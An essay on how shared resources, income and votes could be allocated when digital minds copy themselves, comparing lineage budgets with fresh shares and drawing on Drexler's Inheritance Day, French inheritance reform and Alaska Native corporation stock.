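# Whether copies of a digital mind share their originator's resources or receive their own

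## Why copying is a problem for any rule of equal shares

A digital mind is a mind that runs as software and has interests that count morally. Anyone with the hardware can copy software, so a digital mind could in principle multiply about as easily as a file. When a mind is copied, does the copy live on the original's share of the common resources or receive its own? Human births raise the same question, but more slowly.

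A *copy* is a new running mind that somebody starts from the stored state of an existing one, and that begins with that mind's memories and character. The existing mind is the *originator*. An originator and all its copies, including copies of copies, form a *lineage*. A mind's *share* is the part of a common resource that it has a right to use or draw income from. Rules of equal shares depend on counting individuals. They work tolerably among humans because the count changes slowly and nobody can raise it much on purpose.

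### What a digital mind is assumed to be

Nobody has shown that a digital mind exists, and definitions vary by purpose. *Digital Minds*, by Mogensen, Saad and Butlin, defines one as a conscious individual whose mental life comes from an inorganic computer instead of a brain, where "conscious" means that there is something it is like to be that individual. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (Shiller, 2026) sets consciousness aside and looks for traits that an outsider can observe, such as steady goals, a coherent personality and the ability to learn. The question of shares requires only a running program whose interests give it some claim on resources, and on some accounts of moral status a mind without consciousness could have such interests.

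Philosophers dispute whether digital minds are possible at all. Some theories rule them out by tying consciousness to living tissue, while on others the right computation is enough. Shiller describes digital minds as "largely hypothetical" for now. *Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad 2025) reports an early 2025 survey of 67 researchers and forecasters. The median estimates were a 90 percent chance that digital minds are possible in principle, a 20 percent chance that one would be created by 2030, and a 50 percent chance by 2050. Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably has too many people who already find the subject important, so the figures show little more than that the possibility is worth planning for.

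### Speed and cost

A copy differs from a child mostly in being faster and cheaper to make. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) point out that copying requires only available hardware and produces a fully formed mind at once, whereas human reproduction takes nine months to produce an infant. They expect that population changes which take humans centuries could happen within a fraction of one human lifetime. A human population that grows by 2 percent a year doubles about every 35 years and takes some 350 years to multiply a thousandfold. If a program copied itself once a day, and its copies did the same, its population would grow that much in ten days.

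Copies can multiply only if there are enough machines to run them. Caviola and Saad's respondents named computing power as the likely bottleneck, but a loose one at first, because training a mind takes far more computing power than running it. Whoever had enough to train the first mind could soon run thousands or millions of copies. Shiller expects what people want from such systems to limit their number more than the supply of chips does. The two views are compatible, because Shiller is forecasting minds that somebody wants as companions, assistants or workers. A payment to every mind would give somebody a reason to run copies that no customer wants, and hardware would then become the limit again.

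The *running cost* of a copy is the least it needs each year to keep running. Shulman and Bostrom expect it to fall well below the cost of supporting a human brain and body. In their example, the energy that keeps one human alive for a month would run ten digital minds for a year, so a human would use 120 times as much energy as a digital mind.

The problem does not depend on what the mind is made of. Shulman and Bostrom also imagine humans who could have a baby every few minutes by pouring garden debris into a biochemical reactor. They think such a society would probably restrict how fast people could reproduce, because otherwise its welfare system would soon go bankrupt.

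### Stock and flow

"Equal shares" can refer to a stock or to a flow. A stock is something a society divides once, such as land, mineral deposits, or the right to a fixed fraction of the Sun's output. Sunlight arrives continuously, but the right to a fraction of it stays as allocated unless someone reopens the division. A flow is a payment out of each year's income, and the usual example is a universal basic income, which goes to everyone without conditions.

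In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) suggest that everybody should get at least one quadrillionth of the resources in the accessible universe, which is a stock. They also say that a universal basic income, a flow that copying could exhaust, would require rules on reproduction "in the short run rather than the very long run".

A copy made after a stock has been divided gets a share only if its originator gives up part of its own or the other owners agree to divide the stock again. If nobody acts, the existing holders keep everything. A flow paid per head needs a new list of recipients every year, so a copy made in March is included by default when the next payment is due.

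The protection disappears if every newcomer has a guaranteed slice, however small. Bostrom and Shulman propose the quadrillionth for humans, but they also hold that a human could survive as an emulation, a software simulation of that person's brain, and an emulation could be copied. If each copy counted, a quadrillion of them would claim everything, and one mind could reach that number in fifty doublings. The guarantee itself doesn't limit copying, though a shortage of hardware might stop it earlier.

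### Ten founders and a pool

Suppose a common pool yields 1,000 units a year and ten founders draw 100 units each. At least one of them, founder A, is a digital mind. Running a copy of A takes 1 unit a year, and making one takes almost nothing. The pool's yield is fixed, like the rent from a piece of land, and anything a copy earns by working is in addition to it.

The example leaves out wages because they may not help for long. Shulman and Bostrom describe how copying could continue until a digital mind's wage barely covers its running cost. Such a mind has nothing beyond its upkeep unless it owns assets or receives a transfer, so how well it lives depends on the size of its share.

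Now A copies itself. The yield is still 1,000 units, but eleven minds have some connection to a pool that used to support ten. The copy is an unusual newcomer because it remembers being a founder. At the moment of copying, it has all of A's memories, so if A got its place in the pool by work or by agreement, the copy remembers doing the work or making the agreement.

There are four main ways to treat it:

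- A and its copy divide A's 100 units between them. One fixed share for a whole lineage is a *lineage budget*.
- The copy gets a *fresh share*, a new and equal share out of the pool. The resulting fall in everyone else's share is *dilution*.
- The maker pays for creating the copy. It may owe a *creation fee* before it can make the copy, whether the pool keeps the money or holds it for the copy, or it may have to hand the copy an *endowment* of resources to start with.
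- The copy goes through a *waiting period*, during which it draws no share or only part of one.

A society could combine them.

### A new person, or the same one again

Under a rule of equal shares, each person gets one share. If a copy of A is a new person, it seems to have the same kind of claim as A. If it is A, running in a second place, then A already has its share. Shulman and Bostrom remark in a footnote that it may be unclear which is true even for an exact copy, which could be a new person or "an additional instantiation" of the one it came from.

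The sharpest arguments concern the special case of copies in exactly the same state. In *Quantity of experience*, Bostrom asks whether two brains in identical states have two experiences or only one. He calls these answers Duplication and Unification, and defends Duplication. If Unification were true, copying a brain in severe pain would add no pain to the world, and torture would be less wrong whenever an exact duplicate of the victim's brain state existed elsewhere. An infinite universe would almost certainly contain duplicates of every possible brain state, so on Unification nobody in it could cause any pain or pleasure. Bostrom takes this as a reason to reject Unification. His later paper with Shulman includes the proposition that two runs of the same program produce twice as much conscious experience as one run.

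Others argue against this doubling. In *One Self*, Zuboff (1990) imagines a person and a duplicate who exchange their bodies bit by bit. The two do not seem to trade places at any step, yet they seem to have done so by the end. Zuboff concludes that a single person had both bodies from the start. Bostrom replies to this kind of case that two streams of experience run side by side throughout the exchange, whatever one says about who ends up where. *the ethics of copying conscious states and the many worlds* describes an "Ignore-Copies" view, on which the number of physical copies of an experience is not well defined and so cannot matter morally.

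Wei Dai illustrates the same intuition with a thought experiment in *The Moral Status of Independent Identical Copies*. A hundred identical simulations of our world are running, and the organization that runs them is short of money. It can keep one for certain and shut down the rest, or take a gamble with a 1 percent chance of keeping all hundred and a 99 percent chance of losing them all. The expected number of survivors is one in both cases, so someone who gives each copy full value should be indifferent. Dai prefers to keep one for certain, because extra identical copies seem to add little. One commenter attributed this preference to ordinary risk aversion. Another replied that we would still have to explain why the hundredth simulation, like the hundredth dollar, is worth less than the first.

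Less of this applies to founder A than it might seem, because the arguments about identical copies assume that the copies receive the same inputs and never diverge. A copy of A that takes a different job, or just reads a different message, soon has experiences that A does not, and then even a defender of Unification can count two sets of experiences. That still leaves the number of persons open. Bostrom says that his question is not one of personal identity, and he allows that one person might have two indistinguishable experiences at once. *The Anthropic Trilemma* describes the copying of a sentient program as one person who "has now continued on in two places", even where one successor sees red and the other green.

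Writers on present AI systems have not agreed on how to count them either, partly because they count for different purposes. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, begin with an AI agent that makes seventeen copies of itself to speed up a home internet connection. They want to know whom the law should hold liable, and they count by goals because a penalty deters only an entity whose goals it obstructs. Copies that do not care which of them succeeds therefore count as one agent. The paper also notes that whoever makes a copy must choose whether to copy only the model's weights (the numbers fixed by training) or also its instructions and the whole conversation so far. Only a copy that includes all of these clearly has its originator's memories. *When Should We Protect AI?* (2026), which concerns moral protection, treats each running instance as a separate subject, though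 instances that share information might form a larger whole. *This Is So Claude!* (2026) cites six coherent ways to draw the boundary of an AI self, among them the weights, the single instance and the character. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) allows that no one solution may prove clearly correct.

We can consider the allocation question without waiting for a verdict. Arbel and colleagues write that an AI without computing power "cannot even run", so every running copy uses computing power that another mind could have used. If A makes forty-nine copies, fifty minds are running, and together they use 50 units a year.

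If they are fifty persons, somebody has to decide whether the forty-nine newcomers live on A's share or on everyone's. Being a new person does not settle that. A human child is plainly a new person, and people still argue over how much of its upkeep its parents owe and how much everyone owes. If instead they are one person in fifty places, somebody has to decide whether that person may draw more from the pool than a person who runs in one place, given that keeping all of that person running takes fifty times as much. On either view they need 50 units, and the pool could never keep more than 1,000 such minds running. A view about identity can make one rule look fairer than another, since a lineage budget seems more natural if all the copies are A, but a rule is still needed.

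### Who makes the copy

So far A has copied itself, but a firm that owns the hardware, an employer, a government or a thief could also make the copy. Caviola and Saad's respondents expected companies to lead the production of digital minds in the first decade. Bostrom and Shulman list involuntary copying, alongside imprisonment and murder, among the wrongs that could happen unseen inside a computer. They add that profit-oriented firms and states may lack the sympathies that parents normally have, and that whoever causes a mind to exist has a duty to consider its welfare.

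Who decides to make the copies matters to all four answers. If A chooses to make forty-nine copies, it seems reasonable to ask A to bear some of the cost. If A's employer makes them to get through a busy season, a lineage budget would cut A's income because of a decision A had no part in, while the employer kept the benefit of the work. With fresh shares, the other nine founders would be helping to pay for the employer's workforce.

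Some cases fall between a mind choosing to copy itself and others copying it. Bostrom and Shulman worry about an unusually compliant mind that copies itself into "an enormous exploited underclass" because the market wants workers like it. The originator makes every copy itself, although the demand comes from employers.

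## Dividing one budget among an originator and its copies

The simplest rule is to give copies no additional resources. Under a lineage budget, founder A and all its copies share the 100 units a year that A drew when it was alone. If A makes k copies and they divide the budget equally, each gets 100/(k+1) units. The other nine founders still draw 100 units each, however many copies A makes, and the pool still distributes 1,000 units a year.

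Suppose that A makes one copy, then both of them make one, and so on, so that the lineage doubles at each step.

| Doublings | Minds in the lineage | Units for each mind | Left after running cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100 | 99 |
| 1 | 2 | 50 | 49 |
| 2 | 4 | 25 | 24 |
| 3 | 8 | 12.5 | 11.5 |
| 4 | 16 | 6.25 | 5.25 |
| 5 | 32 | 3.13 | 2.13 |
| 6 | 64 | 1.56 | 0.56 |
| 7 | 128 | 0.78 | none |

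At a running cost of 1 unit a year each, the budget can support at most 100 members. The seventh doubling would produce 128, and 28 of them would have to stop running unless the lineage earned enough in wages to cover their running costs.

Copying costs outsiders nothing, and it costs the lineage as a whole only the running costs of its members. With 64 members, the lineage spends 64 units on staying in existence and has 36 left, whereas A alone had 99 left. A loses the most, because its first copy halves its income. A founder that cares mainly about its own comfort therefore has a good reason not to copy itself, while one that wants as many minds like itself as possible can expand the lineage to 100 members without anyone's permission.

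### Dividing the budget inside the lineage

An equal split among all members brings dilution back on a smaller scale. Suppose a lineage has ten members with 10 units each, and one of them makes ten copies, leaving twenty members with 5 units each. The member that copied itself now holds 55 units together with its copies, while the other nine have each lost half their income through a decision they had no part in. Each can protect its position only by copying itself too, so the lineage could race towards 100 members, each with only enough to keep running.

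The lineage can prevent this by making each member share only its own portion with the copies it makes. The member that wanted ten copies would then have to run eleven minds on 10 units, which is not enough, and the other nine would keep what they had. But a copy's income would now depend on when it was made and by whom. If A gives each new copy half of what it has at the time, the first copy gets 50 units, the second 25 and the sixth 1.56. That leaves A with 1.56 units as well, which is what each member would get if 64 shared the budget equally. Yet this lineage has only seven members, and the first copy still holds half the budget.

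Equal division is the obvious default, and the case for it is stronger among copies than among human heirs. When a person dies without a will, the heirs can appeal to their age, sex or closeness to the dead person, and societies have ranked those claims differently. An originator and its new copy have no such differences, and each knows every argument that the other knows. If neither can tell which of them is the original, no argument favours one over the other, and an equal split spares them from having to find out. If they do know, the originator can object that the share was its own before the copy existed.

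A could also fix the split before copying, while there is only one mind to consult. If A doesn't know whether it will wake up as the original or the copy, it has a selfish reason to be fair, like someone who cuts a cake without knowing which slice they will get. If A instead expects to remain the original and thinks of the copy as somebody else, it lacks that reason and could choose 99 units for itself and 1 for the copy. The copy would remember choosing this split, though it is debatable how much that weakens its complaint against A.

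Leaving the split to the originator year by year is riskier still. A could run 49 copies on 1 unit each and keep 51 for itself, whereas an equal split would give each of the 50 minds 2 units. Copies on 1 unit have no savings and nothing to bargain with, so A could probably get their work for very little. A firm that made the copies would have even less reason to be generous, since it would not live as one of them. A safer rule would distribute the pool directly to its members, in proportions that A registered before copying, and would bar any split that leaves a member with less than 1 unit. Copies that someone else makes without A's consent would have to draw on some other budget.

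### Dividing the resources once, on a fixed date

K. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his writing on nanotechnology, proposed something close to a lineage budget for the ownership of space, though he was thinking of human children, not copies. The proposal is in the notes to his book *Engines of Creation*, and Hal Finney (2001) quoted it at length in a mailing list post, *Re: Land rights*. Drexler first rejected two other ways to distribute resources that nobody owns yet.

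Under homesteading, whoever first uses a thing owns it. Drexler worried that a person with a suitable self-copying machine could release it in space and claim every unclaimed object as fast as the machine could reach it. The opposite policy is to keep redistributing everything so that shares stay equal. Drexler thought this would make everyone poor, because some groups would keep growing and each division would have to cover more people. The standard of living would fall to the lowest level at which any group could still reproduce. Even if 99 percent of people limited their births, the remaining 1 percent could expand until they had absorbed nearly everything.

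Drexler proposed to divide the resources of space equally, but only once. Everyone alive on "Inheritance Day" would receive permanent ownership of an equal part and could sell it, spend it or leave it to descendants. People would provide for their children out of their own share. Drexler hoped that different groups could then pursue very different futures, and that frugal people would do better than wasteful ones. He suggested 12 April 2011 as the date, but no division took place then. It was the fiftieth anniversary of Yuri Gagarin's flight and the thirtieth of the first space shuttle's, and he chose it mainly because any agreement needs a date that many people would think of independently.

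Drexler's note ends with the proposal most relevant to copying. If somebody found a way to speed up human reproduction tenfold or more before the chosen date, Inheritance Day should immediately become 12 April of the previous year. Without this clause, announcing a date would set off a rush to have children before it. Digital minds could multiply much faster than humans. If A doubled its lineage every day for the last ten days, the lineage would have 1,024 minds at the division. With the other nine founders, there would be 1,033 claimants, and A's lineage would receive more than 99 percent of the stock. A cutoff date works only if it falls before copying became possible, or if the people who draw up the list of claimants can agree on whom to count.

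The same difficulty would arise more slowly if countries shared out emission rights by population. If a country's quota grew with every birth, its growth would reduce what other countries could emit. Quotas based on population in a fixed past year would remove that effect, and a country that kept growing would have less for each citizen. This would be hardest on countries that had many young people in the base year, because much of their later growth was already unavoidable by then.

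Finney doubted that anyone could enforce a one-time division of space. Homesteaders are on the spot and can defend what they hold, whereas the owner of a distant asteroid may not notice a trespasser. He imagined asteroids turned into fortresses while the deeds on Earth became "so much worthless paper". He conceded that rewarding homesteaders could set off a terrible race between replicators, but thought one might happen anyway. His objection about enforcement is weaker for an income like the one in the ten founders' example, because whoever pays it can stop paying. A lineage that had taken physical control of its share, or of somebody else's, would be harder to hold to its budget.

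The same idea works with computing power instead of asteroids. Suppose that everyone has become software, and that each person alive at the start receives an equal quota of all the computing power that civilization will ever be able to reach. One person might use the whole quota to stay alive for as long as possible. Another might make several copies that live different lives, restore an old backup or create entirely new people, and accept that the quota will run out sooner. On this view, a mind that goes on living is already choosing to run a slightly later version of itself, and copying is the same choice applied to more than one later version. Nobody needs to decide whether a copy is a new person, because it uses the same amount of its maker's quota either way. A rule that set computing power aside for new persons would require that decision, and would give people a reason to make near-copies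 just different enough to qualify.

### Late arrivals

An equal start need not lead to an equal society. If the American colonists of 1700 had divided all the future wealth of the colonies among themselves, some families would have kept their share together by having few children or leaving everything to the eldest son. Others would have divided theirs among many children. After enough generations, a few heirs would have owned enormous estates and many would have owned almost nothing. Something close to this happened in the plantation South. The gap opens much faster in the founders' example. After six doublings, a member of A's lineage has 1.56 units, while a founder that never copied itself has 100.

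A defender of the budget can answer that A knew what would happen and copied itself anyway. This answer is more convincing when given to A than to its sixty-third copy. The copy remembers the decision, but that decision left 64 minds to live on one founder's share, and the copy lives with the result for as long as it runs. The colonists' poorer descendants could at least work their way up, but a late copy could not if wages for digital minds fall to the cost of running them, as Shulman and Bostrom fear. Its place in the family tree would then permanently determine its standard of living.

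Critics can also ask why the people alive on one particular day should own the future. Wealth was unequal before the division and would become unequal again afterwards, so it is hard to justify equalizing it only at that moment. People who took risks to make the new wealth possible may feel that they deserve more than an equal part. Many others would probably prefer a society that taxes permanent fortunes and uses the money for newcomers. One reply is that people who like redistribution could choose to pool their quotas, while those who only want to keep themselves running could stay out. That helps the people who received a quota, but not someone who arrives later among owners who stayed out.

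A society could soften the rule by paying nine tenths of the income through lineage budgets and dividing the last tenth equally among all minds. With 64 members in A's lineage and nine other founders, each member of A's lineage would receive 2.78 units instead of 1.56, and each of the other founders would receive 91.37 instead of 100. But A's lineage would collect about 178 units in total, where A alone would have collected 100. Its 63 copies cost 63 units to run and bring in 78, so a firm or a founder could profit by creating them. Even a small equal payment restores the reward for copying if the running cost is low enough.

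### Lineages content with less

Foresight Institute's *Iterate the Game*, a chapter of a book on voluntary cooperation, quotes the economist Robin Hanson's argument that most of our descendants will be poor in the long run, whatever the average person today prefers. He says people have grown richer only because income has lately grown faster than population, which cannot continue forever. If income doubled every century, it would multiply by about 10^3000 in a million years, but the galaxy has only about 10^70 atoms. Rich countries have fewer children, but some groups within them, such as the Hutterites, grow much faster than the rest. Unless a strong central authority stops them, Hanson expects such groups to eventually outgrow the economy, until income per person falls close to subsistence.

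A lineage budget limits how far poverty can spread through copying but does not prevent it. If nine founders never copy themselves and A's lineage grows to 100, then 100 of the 109 minds have only enough to cover their running costs. Most minds would be poor, as Hanson predicts. But the nine other founders would hold 900 of the 1,000 units, and A's copying would not have reduced their income. Under Drexler's repeated redistribution, all 109 minds would have about 9 units each, and the number of minds would keep rising. Whether the budget has worked depends on whether we judge it by the typical mind or by the founders who did not copy themselves.

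The limit also depends on whether shares can change hands. Drexler wanted owners to be able to sell. A lineage whose members lived on very little and saved their wages could buy shares from founders who spent freely, and use the income to run more copies. Over time the pool would pass to the lineages content to live on the least. No one's share would have been diluted, since each seller would have agreed to the sale, but the society would end up close to the one Hanson describes.

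*Iterate the Game* offers two replies. The first is that subsistence need not mean suffering, because our picture of it comes from hungry people doing hard physical work. If future work needs no conscious thought, there will be nobody to suffer from doing it. If it does need thought, there is no reason to expect miserable workers to outperform contented ones, and Hanson himself imagines simulated humans who earn barely enough to run but live rich lives in virtual reality. The second is that some people will choose to stay rich instead of multiplying, and in a large enough universe these pockets of surplus could far exceed our present world.

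The argument about suffering is plausible for a typical day, but it doesn't account for drops in income. Each member of a lineage of 64 has 1.56 units, so if the pool's yield fell by more than 36 percent, some of them would have to stop running. In a lineage of 100, any fall would end somebody's existence. The original A, with 100 units, could survive a 98 percent fall. The pockets of surplus also last only as long as the poor majority leaves them alone.

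### Sharing one vote

If each mind had one vote, the 64 members of A's lineage could outvote the nine other founders and replace the lineage budget with a rule that gave them more. Shulman and Bostrom point out that ordinary democratic principles would give a large majority of fast-copying minds control over transfer payments and property. They suggest that whoever makes duplicates might have to share its own voting power with them. A's lineage would then have one of ten votes, and each member would hold one sixty-fourth of that vote.

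Shulman and Bostrom defend the idea by asking what humans would accept if they could produce exact duplicates of themselves. They expect that constitutions would change to keep elections from going to whoever could afford the most voting clones. A restriction we would accept for humans with this power may also be acceptable for digital minds that do have it.

A vote divides more easily than an income because a mind can survive with 1/128 of a vote but not on 1/128 of 100 units. As long as the members of A's lineage agree, their fractions add up to A's original vote and none of them has lost influence. Once they have led different lives and want different things, each has 1/64 of a founder's say over laws that affect it as much as they affect a founder.

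Shulman and Bostrom also suggest a principle of "ontogeny non-discrimination", under which two beings with the same abilities and the same conscious experience have the same moral status even if they came into existence in different ways. The principle covers moral status, and people of equal status often own different amounts, so it doesn't rule out lineage budgets, even if a founder with 100 units and a copy with 1.56 differ only in origin. A child from a family of eight may inherit less than an only child without anyone thinking that the child matters less. It does rule out the argument that copies deserve less because they are only copies. A defender has to justify the smaller share by what the originator owned and what it chose to do with those resources.

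### Equal heirs in France

Families have long divided fixed resources among a growing number of members, and the French Revolution created something close to an experiment. Before 1793, parents in many parts of France could leave their land to a single heir. Reforms that year obliged all parents to divide it equally among their children, including daughters. The social theorist Frédéric Le Play later blamed these laws for France's falling birth rate, which had declined long before those of its neighbours. Gay, Gobbi and Goñi (2026), in *Revolutionary Transition*, tested his claim and found that the reforms reduced fertility by 0.5 children per woman.

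The working paper by Gay, Gobbi and Goñi (2023) describes the method in more detail. The researchers mapped the 141 customs and laws that governed inheritance before the Revolution. They then compared areas that already divided property equally, where the reforms changed little, with areas where the rule changed. Within each group, they compared women who could still have children in 1793 with women who were already too old. They also compared women born just on either side of a border between two inheritance systems. Their estimate of the effect was higher in this paper, at about 0.7 children, or 24 percent of the 2.92 surviving children per woman in the affected areas before the reforms. The gap in fertility between the two kinds of area closed after the reforms.

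Gay and colleagues attribute the effect to the limits on dividing land. Most French farmers lived close to subsistence, and a plot cut into too many pieces would no longer feed a household. An extra child did not threaten the farm when one child took everything, but once all of them inherited, parents had a reason to stop having children earlier. Gay and colleagues do not claim that the reforms alone caused the decline, since births were already falling slowly before 1793. Part of the effect may come from daughters, who could afford to marry later once they had a right to inherit, a mechanism with no counterpart among copies.

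In a sense, French families had a lineage budget both before and after 1793, because the family's land was fixed. Birth rates fell when the law required families to split the land equally among heirs. An originator that can keep 51 units and run 49 copies on 1 unit each is like a father with one favoured heir. It loses much less by multiplying than an originator that must live on 2 units, the same as each copy. If a society wanted the budget to discourage copying as well as protect outsiders, the French evidence would favour equal division over letting the originator decide the split.

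We probably can't learn much more from the comparison with French parents. They went from nearly three surviving children to somewhat more than two, a large change for a population but a small one for software that can multiply a thousandfold in ten days. Parents also cared whether their children could keep a farm going. A firm that copies a mind to fill its orders may have no such concern, and neither may a mind that values its own numbers above everything. An equally shared budget would still protect the other founders from such firms and minds, but it would not slow their copying until the money ran out.

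Heirs usually inherit when someone dies, while an originator keeps running alongside its copies. A couple with two surviving children can leave them as much land per person as the couple had, because the parents no longer need a share. Copying adds a claimant without removing one, so each copy lowers the average share as long as nobody stops running. A French father could divide his farm on paper and still work all of it until he died, but an originator that splits its income equally with its first copy loses half of it immediately.

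When a member of the lineage stops, its portion goes back to the others. Short-lived copies therefore use little of the budget. Forty-nine copies that ran for one month would need only about 4 units between them, so A could use them for a burst of work and have most of its income for the rest of the year. But each member also gains when another ends. If A and a single copy have 50 units each, whichever outlasts the other gets 100. Human heirs sometimes stand to gain from a death too, but they are mostly waiting for one that will come anyway, whereas a digital mind might run indefinitely unless somebody ended it. Shulman and Bostrom already expect economic pressure to erase minds and replace them with more productive ones, and a budget that rewarded the survivors would add to that pressure. The pool could keep the portion of a member that stopped, but then a lineage would become permanently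 poorer whenever it lost someone.

### Shares for everyone alive in 1971

Something like Drexler's Inheritance Day has happened in Alaska. In 1971 the United States Congress settled Alaska Natives' land claims by creating companies for them to own. There were twelve regional corporations in Alaska, a thirteenth that Alaska Natives living elsewhere chose to set up, and more than 200 village corporations. *Issuing New Stock in ANCSA Corporations* (Blair 2016) describes the terms. The corporations received $962.5 million and kept 44 million acres of land. Each Native person who was alive on 18 December 1971 and enrolled received 100 shares in a regional corporation, and most received another 100 in a village corporation. Shareholders could not sell the shares, but they could leave them to heirs and, under later rules, give them to close relatives.

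Anyone born after the December 1971 cutoff depended on relatives for shares, as a copy would under a lineage budget. Holdings have since become smaller. In the 1980s and 1990s, most shareholders of the Bristol Bay Native Corporation (BBNC) had between sixty and seventy shares, according to White, in *A Tradition of Belonging*, and the average is now about forty-five. Anchorage Daily News' *ANCSA made only Natives born before December 1971 corporate shareholders* (2021) describes Hallie Bissett, who ran an association of village corporations and had inherited only three shares in the regional corporation around Anchorage. Her quarterly dividend was sometimes $20. Gerad Godfrey, born in 1972, watched three older siblings receive dividends of thousands of dollars while he had nothing until he inherited some of his grandmother's stock. The cutoff treated children of the same parents differently,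 and a similar rule would do the same to copies made the day before and the day after a budget was divided.

Many Alaska Natives felt that their children should own part of the corporations in their own right. Congress amended the law in 1988 so that a corporation could issue new shares to Natives born after the cutoff, and in 1992 it extended this to their descendants. Issuing the shares was optional, and no one could receive more than 100 of them. Blair explains that the decision needs approval from the board and a majority of the shares represented at a meeting. People without shares therefore have no say in whether they get any, and shareholders who vote in favour may reduce their own dividends.

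They have decided slowly. Blair reports that by 2016, shareholders of six of the twelve regional corporations had voted to issue shares to people born after 1971. The number was still six in 2021, when the Anchorage Daily News put the total, including village corporations, at only about a dozen of some 200. Village corporations lagged partly because the process is expensive and needs lawyers, actuaries and consultants. In 2025 White counted nine of the twelve regional corporations, including Bristol Bay and Bering Straits, which both held their votes on 4 October that year.

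Dilution was the main objection throughout, because a corporation has a limited sum to distribute and more shares mean less for each. Some older shareholders in remote villages live partly on dividends. Godfrey opposed new shares even though the cutoff had once excluded him, and argued that the original shareholders had earned their income. Afognak, a village corporation, paid about $20,000 a year to a holder of 100 shares. Its owners had gone without early dividends so that the company could invest the money, while relatives with shares in another corporation were buying boats. Board members and large shareholders also stood to lose votes. But Joe Nelson, who chaired the Sealaska corporation, called the worry about diluted stock "a very Western, normal-corporation way of thinking" and said a Native corporation should act in the interest of the next generations. Many younger people said they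 wanted a voice and a connection to the land more than money.

Radio Canada International's *Descendant dilemma looms for Alaska Native corporations* (2015) reports that 69 percent of respondents to a 2014 Bristol Bay survey favoured letting descendants become shareholders. In answer to a follow-up question, they said they did not want their own shares diluted. The corporation decided to wait. Calista, in the poorest region of the state, went ahead with admitting descendants in 2015 and prepared to grow from 13,000 shareholders to as many as 43,000.

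Bristol Bay eventually decided to give each descendant 20 shares, against the original 100, partly to limit dilution, its chief executive, Jason Metrokin, told the public radio station KDLG (2025). The corporation expects about 12,000 descendants to be eligible, roughly as many people as now hold original shares. If original shareholders hold 45 shares on average, and the same total dividend is split equally among all shares, giving each descendant 20 shares would cut the dividend per share by about 31 percent, and giving each 100 would cut it by about 69 percent. Bering Straits chose 50 shares, according to BSNC's *2025 Annual Meeting Election Results* (2025). Other corporations have issued new shares in stages, and Sealaska gave its elders 100 extra non-voting shares to make up for what they would lose.

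These votes ended the pure lineage budget but did not put newcomers on equal terms. The change was also easier for the Alaskan corporations than it would be for the founders, whose pool is fixed at 1,000 units. The corporations could grow, and Bristol Bay had raised its dividends every year from 1978 to at least 2015, so existing shareholders could hope that growth would make up for a smaller share. The descendants also arrived slowly. In 2015, more than forty years after the cutoff, Bristol Bay estimated that admitting them would double its membership from 10,000 to 20,000. The corporations therefore had decades to run surveys, hold meetings and change their minds, whereas A's lineage could outnumber the other founders in four doublings.

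The corporations also rely on a device that would not carry over to digital minds. Most new shares are "life estate" stock, which returns to the corporation when the holder dies and can then go to somebody else. BBNC (2024) presented such shares as a way to reduce the impact of a new class of shareholders that might double its membership. Blair notes that they keep the total number of shares much lower than inheritable stock would. This works only because shareholders die. A digital mind that kept paying for its hardware and electricity could hold a life-estate share indefinitely.

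## Giving every copy a fresh share

The Alaskan corporations that admitted descendants went part of the way towards giving every newcomer a fresh share. In the full version, a copy draws exactly what a founder draws. If a pool yields R units a year for N founders, and one founder makes k copies, the pool has N + k claimants and each draws R/(N + k). The copier's lineage has k + 1 members, so its income is

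R(k + 1)/(N + k).

In the founders' example, R is 1,000 and N is 10. Founder A's first copy raises the lineage's total from 100 units a year to 181.8. A's share drops to 90.9, as do the shares of the other nine founders, who took no part in the decision.

| Copies A makes | Minds in all | Share of each mind | Income of A's lineage | Left after the lineage's running costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | 100 | 99 |
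| 1 | 11 | 90.9 | 181.8 | 179.8 |
| 10 | 20 | 50 | 550 | 539 |
| 40 | 50 | 20 | 820 | 779 |
| 85 | 95 | 10.5 | 905.3 | 819.3 |
| 200 | 210 | 4.8 | 957.1 | 756.1 |
| 990 | 1,000 | 1 | 991 | 0 |

When A's lineage divided one budget equally, the first copy cost A half its income and cost the other founders nothing. With fresh shares, all ten founders give up 9.1 units each to fund the copy's 90.9, so A pays a tenth of the copy's share and the others pay the rest. With N founders, the maker of the first copy always pays 1/N of that copy's share, so among a million founders A would pay a millionth.

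### Who gains from a copy

A is still slightly poorer for having made the copy, so a founder that thinks of its copy as a stranger has a weak reason not to make one. The lineage's gain matters to A only if A cares about the copy, controls how the copy spends its income, or can merge with it later.

A can benefit from making the copy even if it cares only a little about it. A gives up 9.1 units and the copy gets 90.9, of which it spends 1 on running. A therefore benefits if it values a unit in the copy's hands at more than about a tenth of a unit in its own. In a larger society of N founders the threshold falls to roughly 1/N, so among a million founders almost any goodwill towards the copy would be enough. A also seems unlikely to be completely indifferent, because the copy starts out with all of A's plans. If A wants to write a long history of the world, a copy that spends its share on the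 same history is helping A.

Control is a stronger motive because the maker need not care about the copy. Suppose a firm with no share of its own makes 90 copies of A and owns the hardware they run on. The pool now supports 100 minds with 10 units each. If the firm charges each copy 9 units a year above its running cost, it collects 810 units, and it loses nothing to dilution because it had no share. A's share drops from 100 units to 10, and A may not have agreed to the copying. Each copy is entitled to the same share as a founder but has nothing left after paying the firm. To prevent this, a society would have to limit what hosts can charge, or let copies take their shares to another host.

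Merging means joining two minds into one that has the memories of both. Nobody knows whether digital minds could do this. If they could, A might copy itself, collect both shares for a year, then merge with its copy and have 179.8 units left, instead of the 99 it would have had alone. Even a completely selfish A would then want copies, and it could avoid most of their running cost by making them just before each payment and archiving them afterwards.

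The rule also favours running more minds over running one mind faster. Shulman and Bostrom point out that a digital mind can pay for faster hardware and so experience more subjective time in each calendar year. They expect the gains to be roughly proportional to the cost at low speeds. With 2 units, then, A could run one mind at double speed or two minds at normal speed, and either way produce about two years of experience per calendar year. But running two minds would bring in two shares instead of one.

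### Where copying stops

A lineage that wants the largest income after running costs should keep adding copies as long as each brings in more than the 1 unit it costs to run. If A already has k copies, the next one adds

R(N − 1)/((N + k)(N + k + 1))

to the lineage's income. The first copy adds 9,000/(10 × 11), or 81.8 units. The 85th adds 1.008 and the 86th only 0.987, so a lone copier stops at 85. By then A's lineage has 819 units left after running costs, and the nine other founders have 10.5 units each.

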